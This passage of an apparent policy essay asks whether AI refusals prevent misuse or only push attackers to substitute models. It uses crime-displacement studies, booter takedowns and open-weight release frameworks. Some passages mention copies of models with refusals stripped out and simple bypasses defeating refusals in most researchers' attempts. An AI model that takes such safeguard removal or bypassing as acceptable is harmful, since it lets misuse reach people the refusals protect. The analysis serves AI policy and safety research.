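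**Weighted displacement quotient = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) / (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)**

R, D and C are the numbers of crimes in the treated, buffer and control areas, and b and a stand for before and after.

Suppose new locks on a housing estate cut burglaries there from 200 a year to 100. Burglaries in the surrounding streets rise from 100 to 130, and those in a similar district across town stay at 400. The top of the fraction is 130/400 − 100/400, or 0.075. The bottom is 100/400 − 200/400, or −0.25. The quotient is therefore −0.3, so the rise in the surrounding streets cancelled 30% of the fall on the estate. A quotient below −1 would mean that displacement was larger than the fall on the estate.

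If every displaced burglary happened inside the buffer, this 0.3 is s × e in the prevented-harm formula, the fraction of blocked harm that people still do by other means.

Guerette also gives real figures from a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, where the police and others used measures ranging from better lighting to youth work. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. These counts give a quotient of about +0.26, although the guide prints 0.411. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits, a fall in crime beyond the places, people or times that the measure targeted.

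Chance could easily explain the fall in the Lancashire buffer, though. Assuming crimes happen independently, the fall in the treated area, relative to the control, is about four times the typical chance variation, while the fall in the buffer is about equal to it.

For an open-weight model, the treated area would be the model as released, and the buffer would be all the substitutes. Guerette warns that a buffer much larger than the treated area can hide displacement. If 50 fraudsters leave a new model for one older checkpoint that 60 were already using, the rise is obvious, but nobody will notice if they scatter among models that 10,000 others use. Nobody counts the use of models on private computers, and a control is hard to find because every new release changes what all attackers can use.

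### Diffusion of benefits and what the reviews found

Guerette gives two reasons why a crime prevention measure might also reduce crime outside its target. Offenders may not know how far the measure extends, so they overestimate the risk of getting caught elsewhere. They may also decide that the rewards no longer justify the effort. For example, after street closures and heavy policing at a street prostitution market in London, many of the women quit instead of moving, because they had been doing it only as an easy way to make money.

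A refusal could have a similar effect if someone concluded that every AI model would refuse, or that AI companies were watching. No one has measured this effect, but it seems more plausible for a beginner using a website than for someone running a model offline, where nobody is watching.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding instead of trying to change offenders. Many of the evaluations looked for more than one kind of displacement, and Guerette's guide breaks down the results.

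| What offenders might change | Observations | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The review's stated total is 574 observations, two more than the rows add up to, but this doesn't affect the percentages. The balance between displacement and diffusion in the bottom row, which people often cite as evidence that displacement is no more common than its opposite, depends on the observations about place. In the other 300 observations, researchers found displacement in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Switching to another AI model is a change of method. The review has only 49 observations of that kind, and in those displacement was almost twice as common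 as diffusion.

These are also percentages of observations, not of crimes, so displacement in 26% of observations could mean that a handful of crimes moved each time or that nearly all of them did. In the thirteen studies that allowed a comparison, displacement to other places was smaller on average than the gain. Guerette adds that many of the studies had weak designs and that offenders may move to places or offences for which researchers have no data.

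Earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions. Eck found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies. Hesseling found none in 40% of 55 studies, so most reported at least some. Later reviewers identified 43 studies of measures covering areas larger than a crime hot spot, and also found that displacement was uncommon. Together these reviews are good evidence that blocked crime does not always move, but weak evidence about how often people switch between two nearly identical tools, because few street crimes offer that choice.

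### Suicide and the British gas supply

The most striking case of low displacement comes from suicide prevention. Until the 1960s, the gas piped to British homes contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and it was the most common means of suicide. Over the next decade or so, the gas industry changed how it made gas and then moved to natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide. It did so for commercial reasons, which makes the change an unusually clean natural experiment.

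Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, used the removal of carbon monoxide from domestic gas to argue that removing an opportunity can prevent an act instead of displacing it. In 1963, 5,714 people in England and Wales died by suicide, 2,368 of them using domestic gas. In 1975, 3,693 people died by suicide, 23 of them using gas. Gas suicides had fallen by 2,345 and suicides by other means had risen by 324, a net fall of 2,021. Even if all 324 people would otherwise have used gas, the rise in other methods offset only 14% of the fall in gas suicides.

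Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, had already found that gas suicides fell markedly as carbon monoxide in the gas fell, among men and women of every age group, in England and Wales and in Scotland. It is hard to think of another social change that would have reduced suicides by that one method in all those groups at that time.

The total number of suicides could still have fallen partly for other reasons. An article in New Society (1973) pointed to the work of the Samaritans, a helpline charity for people in distress, and to disagreement among professionals about how to classify self-destructive behaviour. If suicides by other means would have declined even without the change in the gas, the 14% understates how many people switched.

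Removing the carbon monoxide seemed to have less effect on total suicides in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew argued in *Crime as Opportunity* that suicides by other methods happened to be rising there at the same time, which hid the benefit. That may well be right, but displacement would also cause a rise in other methods. The English figures are persuasive mainly because total suicides fell so much.

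The New Society article made another objection that matters more for AI. Attempted suicides by self-poisoning had increased, which suggested that some people had switched to a method that doctors could more often treat. In the formula, s might have been high and e low. If 14% of the blocked deaths still occurred, death counts alone can't show whether, for example, 14% of people switched to something equally lethal or 70% switched to something a fifth as lethal.

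For suicide prevention, the difference hardly affects the conclusion, since fewer people died in either case. But if most people switched and survived, the gas case is weaker evidence that refusals prevent harm. An attacker who finds a well-made copy of a model with its refusals removed has a substitute with an e close to 1, so a switching share of 70% would leave about 70% of the harm in place.

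### Hijackers, drug makers and darknet markets

Where people have a lasting goal, substitution can be much stronger. Airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973. Dugan and colleagues studied hijackings from 1931 to 2003 and found that metal detectors and tougher enforcement significantly reduced them (summarised in Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). But Enders and Sandler (1993) examined several kinds of terrorist attack together and found that other kinds of hostage-taking rose as hijackings fell, which a study of hijackings alone would have missed.

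The metal detectors may still have been worthwhile, since a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than a hijacking. Guerette calls displacement benign if the new crime does less harm and malign if it does more. Displacement is benign when an attacker leaves a tuned model for a weaker one. It may be malign when an attacker moves from a monitored website to a copy of a model on a private computer, where nobody can detect an attack in preparation.

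In 1995, the US government cut off major suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half. But drug makers found other sources. The price was back to normal within four months, and purity and hospital admissions had nearly returned to their earlier levels within 18 months. The disruption still spared many people serious harm while it lasted.

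Darknet markets, which sell drugs and other illegal goods through anonymised websites, have recovered faster. According to Collier and colleagues, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that a large police operation called Onymous reduced the number of active dealers, and to a smaller extent drug consumption, for about two months. The operation had no observable long-term effect on the trade. When police closed the market AlphaBay, customers flocked to another, Hansa, which Dutch police were secretly monitoring. Publicity can even help sellers, since Ladegaard found that revenue on drug markets rose after well-publicised prison sentences.

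### Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

The closest parallel to casual misuse of AI is probably the market in "booters", websites that charge as little as a few dollars a month to flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Many customers have little technical skill, and some are teenagers trying to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier and colleagues) compared weekly attack counts with the number expected from the trend and the time of year. The counts came from honeypots, decoy machines that attackers try to use to amplify their traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison for two later waves of seizures, using four sources of attack counts.

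| Action | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the biggest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | no clear fall | – |

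Even the larger falls prevent only a small share of a year's attacks. A 32% reduction lasting ten weeks prevents about 6% of them, and a 20–40% reduction lasting six weeks prevents between 2% and 5%.

The true effects may be even smaller. Attacks often dip around Christmas without any police action, and two of the four sources used by Vu and colleagues also showed a significant dip the year before the seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) also found only a temporary reduction after the 2018 seizures. Collier and colleagues think its estimate was lower than their own because it covered only a few months and so could not adjust for seasonal changes.

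Many booters, which are sites that sell denial-of-service attacks, came back quickly after their web addresses were seized. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports that after the 2018 seizures, one booter switched to an address it had registered in advance and was among the world's million most popular sites within three days. The seizures had also left in place the badly configured machines that booters use to amplify their traffic. Of the 48 booters that lost their addresses in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours.

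But the revived sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had. Vu and colleagues also ran the page shown to visitors to the seized sites. About 75% of these visitors, counted by IP address, tried only one of the seized sites. That suggests that most customers had no list of alternatives ready, although the researchers couldn't see who went to a site that was still running. The two biggest booters survived both waves, and new ones opened. Attacks recovered within about six weeks, even though the revived sites never regained their audience.

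PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, which left customers of one site, vDOS, with Bitcoin as the alternative. According to Collier and colleagues, Brunt and colleagues found that only 11% of those who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. This is close to a direct measurement of how many ordinary customers switch when they meet a small obstacle. Some of the other 89% may have gone to a rival that still took PayPal, and vDOS probably stayed profitable. Booters have since moved largely to cryptocurrency, so this obstacle has probably faded as customers learned to use it.

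From late 2017 to mid-2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones kept rising. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly kept new people out, since existing customers already knew where to find booters. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. Its apparent effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

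Like these advertisements, a refusal reaches people when they first try something. But it is much less threatening, because the advertisements came from the police, while a model running on someone's own computer can't report the user to anybody.

### Do the conditions for low displacement hold?

Guerette relates displacement to how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and how many other opportunities are nearby. He cautions that much of this is theory with little direct testing, but it fits the cases above fairly well. Displacement is most likely to be low when people act on impulse, when the alternatives are hard to use or unfamiliar, and when nothing close to the original is available.

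Impulsive people misuse AI, as the Grok episode showed, but mostly through websites or apps that other people run. The gas and PayPal results are therefore a better guide to these impulsive users than to people who already run open-weight models and can switch to another with one more download.

Familiarity also affects these two groups differently. Guerette expects displaced crime to stay close to its original place and method, because new ones take time to learn. For someone who already runs models, a copy with its refusals removed is about as close as an alternative can be. But someone who has only used models through a website would find running one unfamiliar, and many booter customers gave up when faced with what was probably a smaller step. That obstacle disappears if another website offers the copy ready to use.

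Open-weight models most clearly fail the condition that close equivalents be scarce. The British gas industry changed the supply to every home, and nobody could store the old gas. Tuning one new model is more like piping safe gas into new houses while every existing house keeps the old kind. The condition can hold briefly if a model is far ahead of its rivals and nobody has yet published a good copy of it with the refusals removed.

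After crackdowns, methamphetamine makers had to find new chemicals, and booter operators had to set up new addresses and win back customers. A model file doesn't have to be rebuilt, so once a good copy is in circulation, only people who haven't heard of it or can't run it are still delayed. We therefore can't use the six or ten weeks of disruption from booter takedowns to estimate how long refusals in an open model will work. For someone who follows the forums where copies appear, the delay could be a few days.

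These studies may overstate how much attackers would switch models, because most of them concern something that people were already using and then lost. A booter customer whose site disappears knows that the attacks work and that other sites sell them. When a developer tunes a model before release, nobody outside the company has used the untuned version, and a beginner who meets a refusal may not know that any model would have complied. This advantage of tuning before release shrinks as more people gain experience with models that don't refuse.

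### Casual misusers and determined groups

The two later waves of booter seizures show how much the type of user matters. The first wave drove away most visitors to the seized sites, and 23 of the 48 booters never returned. In the second wave, the police seized 11 booters, nine of which they had seized before. All 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours. Traffic to the sites that had come back after the first wave fell by 70% but recovered in two weeks, and the number of attacks hardly changed. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave had left a smaller, more committed group of users, and that takedowns may remove only the least committed users.

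Refusals probably sort people in the same way. The evidence suggests that a substantial share of casual misusers will give up even when a free substitute exists, but it doesn't show how large that share is. The 11% who switched to Bitcoin and the 14% of gas deaths that reappeared are results for particular obstacles and particular people, so using them in the formula for open-weight models would be guessing. An s of 1 still looks unlikely for people who want to harass a classmate or try a small fraud, at least while using a substitute takes more than a click.

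Driving away only the casual users can still be very valuable. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), which summarizes research by Vu and colleagues, argues that turning booters from easy tools for teenagers and gamers into niche services for committed criminals would count as a win. This reasoning holds for denial-of-service attacks, but much less well for harms that a few committed people could cause by themselves.

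The findings of low displacement mostly don't carry over to organised criminals and terrorists, who have lasting goals, time to learn and often someone with technical skill. The hijacking and darknet studies suggest that these groups adapt. Even so, metal detectors could save lives, because a group that could no longer get weapons onto a plane had to try a different kind of attack, often a less deadly one. This benefit applies poorly to refusals, since a group that meets one can often go on with the same plan using a copy of the same model. Filtering a model's training data is more like installing metal detectors, because it can force the group to fall back on a less effective option.

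## Estimates and release rules that take substitutes into account

Developers and governments have to decide which models to release, and how much to spend on safeguards, before anyone has measured how many attackers switch to another model. They rely on rough estimates of harm and on written rules for comparing a new model with what attackers can already get. Most of these estimates and rules are about how much harm a release adds, and very few cover what an attacker would do after a refusal.

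### A guess of 100,000 deaths a year

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) guesses that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year, averaged over possible outcomes. Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic that kills millions.

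Greenblatt puts deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks these models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require a rise of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than COVID. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain, because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are and on whether early attacks would inspire imitators. In a comment on the post, Vasco Grilo calculated from the record since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics already kill about 2.4 million people a year in expectation. Greenblatt's 100,000 would add about 4% to that.

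The estimate applies only to models that give amateurs significant help. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that the best closed models of mid-2025 had no clear effect on whether novices completed the central tasks, though models have improved a good deal since.

Greenblatt's baseline is a world in which nobody releases open-weight models this capable and developers of closed models have good safeguards. His figure is therefore the harm from the whole class of models, not from one release. It has no term for switching and doesn't need one, since attackers in the baseline world have no open model at that level to switch to. Anyone applying the figure to a single developer's decision would need to adjust it, because the first such release might account for most of the 100,000 deaths and a fifth model of equal ability for almost none.

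He also guesses that filtering virology out of the training data, or training the model to lose that knowledge, might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, though he puts question marks after both numbers. These safeguards are imperfect because terrorists could train the knowledge back in, but that would be a nuisance and might not work as well. Refusal training isn't on his list of safeguards for open-weight models.

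If every developer at that level filtered its data, a two- or threefold cut would save 50,000 to 67,000 lives a year in expectation. If only one developer filtered, and an equally capable unfiltered model came out four months later, filtering would save a one-time total of about 17,000 to 22,000 lives, or fewer if some attackers waited for the unfiltered model. If an unfiltered equivalent were already available, filtering would save almost no lives. Even the four-month saving would easily justify the extra computation, since filtering took less than 1% of the training computation in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

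Greenblatt thinks much better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, with serious identity checks on customers, could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. Screening has an advantage over anything a developer does to its own model, because it applies to any terrorist who orders DNA, whichever model gave the instructions.

Despite his estimate, Greenblatt doesn't oppose these releases. He thinks open-weight models help outside researchers make AI safer and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so he expects even a modest reduction in that risk to outweigh the deaths. He also thinks people worried about takeover would hurt themselves politically by fighting supporters of open models. He doesn't campaign for release either, and describes it as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He expects open releases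 to become harmful overall once models can speed up AI research substantially, or can survive and copy themselves without human help.

His conclusion depends more on how open models affect the risk of extinction than on the 100,000 figure. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so lowering the chance of everyone dying by 0.0012 percentage points would save 100,000 lives in expectation. Anyone who thinks open models reduce the risk by even that much will agree with him, while anyone who thinks they increase it by that much, for instance by spreading research that makes AI more powerful, will disagree. Greenblatt accepts that open models also increase the risk in this way, but he doesn't set out the calculation that makes him think they reduce it more.

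### Asking experts about switching

Grilo asked whether anyone had modelled these deaths more formally. Greenblatt replied that he knew of models based on expert surveys but thought they weren't yet public.

The safeguards model by Clymer and colleagues uses expert judgement for one important input, how long a novice would keep trying. The modelled novice can persist or give up, but cannot switch to another AI model.

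Including a substitute model lowers the estimated delay. In the earlier example, an attacker needed answers to 100 requests and could use five a day, so the work took 20 days without safeguards and 50 with them. Suppose a weaker open model takes two days to set up and gives four useful answers a day. The attacker can then finish in 27 days, so the safeguards add seven days instead of 30. An attacker willing to spend 30 days would fail if the safeguarded assistant were the only one available, but can succeed by switching. Even better safeguards can't delay an attacker longer than switching to the best alternative would.

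The cybersecurity model in the second section multiplies the number of attackers by their attempts, their success rate and the damage. It has no obvious place for switching either, but it can still account for it, because a developer's safeguards would reduce attempts or success rates by less if attackers switched to other models.

A survey would also do better to ask each expert what share of attackers would leave the tuned model, how many of those would switch to another model, and how well the substitute would work. Suppose it instead asked for the yearly deaths if a developer releases a model untuned, and the answers ranged from 10,000 to 1 million. It then asked for the deaths if the developer tunes the model. If tuning prevents 5% of the deaths, subtracting one set of guesses from the other would not reveal it. Experts who disagree wildly about the total could still roughly agree on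 the fraction prevented, though they might be wrong about that too, since they have seen little evidence on what people do after a refusal.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that starts from evidence about one kind of misuse instead of an overall guess. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse.
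2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing the material.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open models add once those defences have done their work.
5. Assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, perhaps with the help of open models.
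6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, all of which identified a threat at least in part. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk, four left out their uncertainties and assumptions, and three didn't discuss existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues marked four of the six steps as absent for the MIT event at which participants tried to obtain a virus.

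They then tried the method on two harms. They judged that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could use a model that somebody else had adapted to imitate a particular person, and many image models ran on a phone or laptop. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way, and defenders could use the same tools.

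The second judgement is now out of date, and their sixth step helps to explain why. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. In 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which built exploits nearly as well as a closed model that Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders.

The method accounts for substitutes when estimating the harm a release adds. It doesn't track attackers who switch from one model to another, but it could easily be extended to do so. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with a hypothetical baseline as well as with the world as it is. If the baseline is the same model released without refusal training, the fourth step is to estimate the harm that tuning prevents.

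The method doesn't determine whether a developer should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it can't be used to weigh benefits against risks or to account for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Marginal risk as government advice and industry practice

The July 2024 NTIA report cites the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Most commenters during its preparation, including companies, campaign groups and academics, agreed that the government should consider marginal risk. NTIA did not want to restrict open models more tightly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time", but should monitor the risks and maintain its ability to act quickly.

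NTIA called marginal risk "extremely difficult" to quantify and didn't try to. It suggested watching for early warnings, such as the capabilities of the best closed models, which open models would probably match within months or years. It also saw a serious problem with waiting for evidence, because researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a release was dangerous may arrive only when nobody can reverse it.

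The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 applies this idea in its advice to developers. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published it with Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), the developer of GLM-5.3. The framework cites Kapoor and colleagues on marginal risk and sorts models into three zones. Developers can release the weights in full for models in the green zone, should restrict or stage the release in the yellow zone, and should suspend it in the red zone.

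A model reaches the green zone only if its risk is acceptable even after other people have removed its refusals or retrained it for harm. Refusal training therefore can't make a full release acceptable. The framework still recommends safeguards, even if anyone can disable them, because they deter unsophisticated users and prevent accidents.

Its rule for how closely to examine a model is less convincing. The framework recommends the most intensive checks for models that exceed the best closed ones, standard checks for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below them. But an attacker who wants to work in private will compare a new open model with other open models. A release could fall well short of the best closed model and still be the strongest one anyone can run without supervision. GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems when it came out, yet it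 could complete multi-stage attacks that its open predecessor could not.

### What developers do when a rival is less careful

Some developers have written down what they will do if a rival releases a dangerous model without good safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest clause. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

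Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI updated the framework. A reasonable argument for the clause is that if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, OpenAI's safeguards prevent little harm and still get in the way of legitimate users. But the clause lets the least careful developer set the minimum, because almost any safeguard is more protective than those of a rival whose model refuses almost nothing. The other main protection depends on what OpenAI counts as a meaningful increase, and a series of small increases could each fall below that threshold.

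By contrast, OpenAI's test for whether a model is dangerous uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A rival's release in 2026 therefore can't make the model look harmless on that test, and can only affect how strong OpenAI thinks the safeguards need to be. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. By August the company was revising its safety controls because of its models' hacking ability, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, so the clause may change.

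Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses several baselines. To decide which catastrophes to plan for, Meta asks whether someone could cause them with existing tools, excluding general-purpose AI such as rivals' models. One way a model can reach the "critical" threshold is if deploying it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack that Meta can't prevent. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable it. But the model would still reach the "high" threshold if it could substantially contribute to the attack, and Meta would still have to reduce the risk before deploying it.

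For open releases, Meta tests its safeguards against adversaries who can retrain the model, so refusals that a hobbyist can remove should carry little weight in those tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models but first wanted to be sure that they did not add new levels of risk. Because this standard concerns marginal risk, it becomes easier to meet each time another company releases a strong model.

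Anthropic keeps its models closed, but it has faced the same question about rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the company's 2026 policy, explains that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the company's honesty about what it can promise, but raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

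The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that it advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because developers can't easily monitor an open model after release, the code emphasizes pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. These duties apply to a developer's own model, so they are harder to negotiate down than a promise that depends on what rivals do.

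The code also covers people who modify a model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, they take on the original developer's role if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very capable model might qualify. The rule could deter a company from doing this, but it probably wouldn't deter an anonymous hobbyist.

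### Ten releases that each add 5%

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose attackers cause 100 incidents a year, and each new open model raises the risk 5% above its level after the previous release.

| Releases so far | Incidents a year | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 116 | 5% | 16% |
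| 4 | 122 | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |

A rule that allows any release adding less than 10% would approve all ten. Each developer could truthfully report that its model made little difference, even though the ten together raised the yearly number of incidents by 63%. A percentage can also make a large harm look small. The 100,000 deaths in Greenblatt's estimate raise expected deaths from pandemics by only about 4%.

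The usual reply is that refusing one release changes little if the others go ahead. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Suppose the ten releases are a month apart and the fourth developer withholds its model. The rate stays at 116 incidents a year for one more month instead of rising to 122. Then the fifth model comes out, as capable as it would have been anyway, and raises the rate to 128, so the fourth developer has prevented about half an incident.

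This reply assumes that the models are substitutes, each a little better than the last. If each one enabled a different kind of attack, leaving one out would permanently reduce the final rate from 163 to 155. The reply is also weaker when only a few developers make the leading open models. If two or three of them waited, attackers might have to use older models for months.

Developers can use the same reply to justify skipping refusal training, as in the earlier example of three equivalent models.

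A fixed baseline solves part of the problem. If the rule compared every model with the initial risk and allowed an increase of up to 20%, the first three releases would pass and the fourth would fail. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 works this way, although it leads to stronger safeguards, not necessarily a ban. But a fixed baseline also counts dangers that others have already created against a new model. Blocking the fourth release would do little good if attackers could already get an equally capable model from a developer outside the rules. So I think a regulator needs both comparisons. A fixed baseline shows whether total risk has become too high, and a comparison with current substitutes shows whether blocking or tuning the next model would reduce it.

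Another proposal is to limit the cumulative risk directly, but someone would then have to divide the allowed increase among developers. If a regulator approved models in order of arrival until the total risk had risen by 20%, the first three developers would use up nearly all of the allowed increase, and every developer would have a reason to release sooner. A limit would also need to cover developers in several countries, and someone would have to measure increases of 5%, which current tests could easily miss.

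The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the milder recommendation that developers periodically review whether the combined trend in capabilities calls for a different threshold. Such a review will restrain a developer only if someone has decided beforehand what result would stop a release.

Some people would oppose releases early, while the harm is still small, to set a precedent for later, more dangerous models. Greenblatt isn't persuaded, because he thinks campaigners would have to fight hard for a demand they only half believed in and might gain little from winning.

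Defences can also offset the increases. If better security cut incidents by 5% between one release and the next, the total would stay almost flat. This is a reason to count what defenders gain from open models, but it doesn't justify assuming that defenders will always keep up.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

By delaying the release of a model's weights, a developer can give security partners access before the public. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 and let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings during that time. Axios reports that Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. The company acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

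Suppose the model would let attackers cause 52 more incidents a year than they could with older models. Holding it back for two weeks would prevent about two incidents. If defenders used the delay to fix flaws that would have led to 5% of the extra incidents over the following year, they would prevent between two and three more. This second benefit depends on people installing the fixes. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 itself turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the fixes had reached users.

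Waiting also has a downside for defenders. Hugging Face used the older GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after closed US models had declined to help, so the two-week wait for the new model might have kept a security team from using it in a similar investigation.

The delay ended when the weights came out, and the refusals added little protection after that, since simple bypasses worked in most of the Anthropic researchers' attempts. A longer delay would have helped, but only for a limited time. Even if Zhipu had never published GLM-5.3, attackers would have had a leading open model to download within about three months, because Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.
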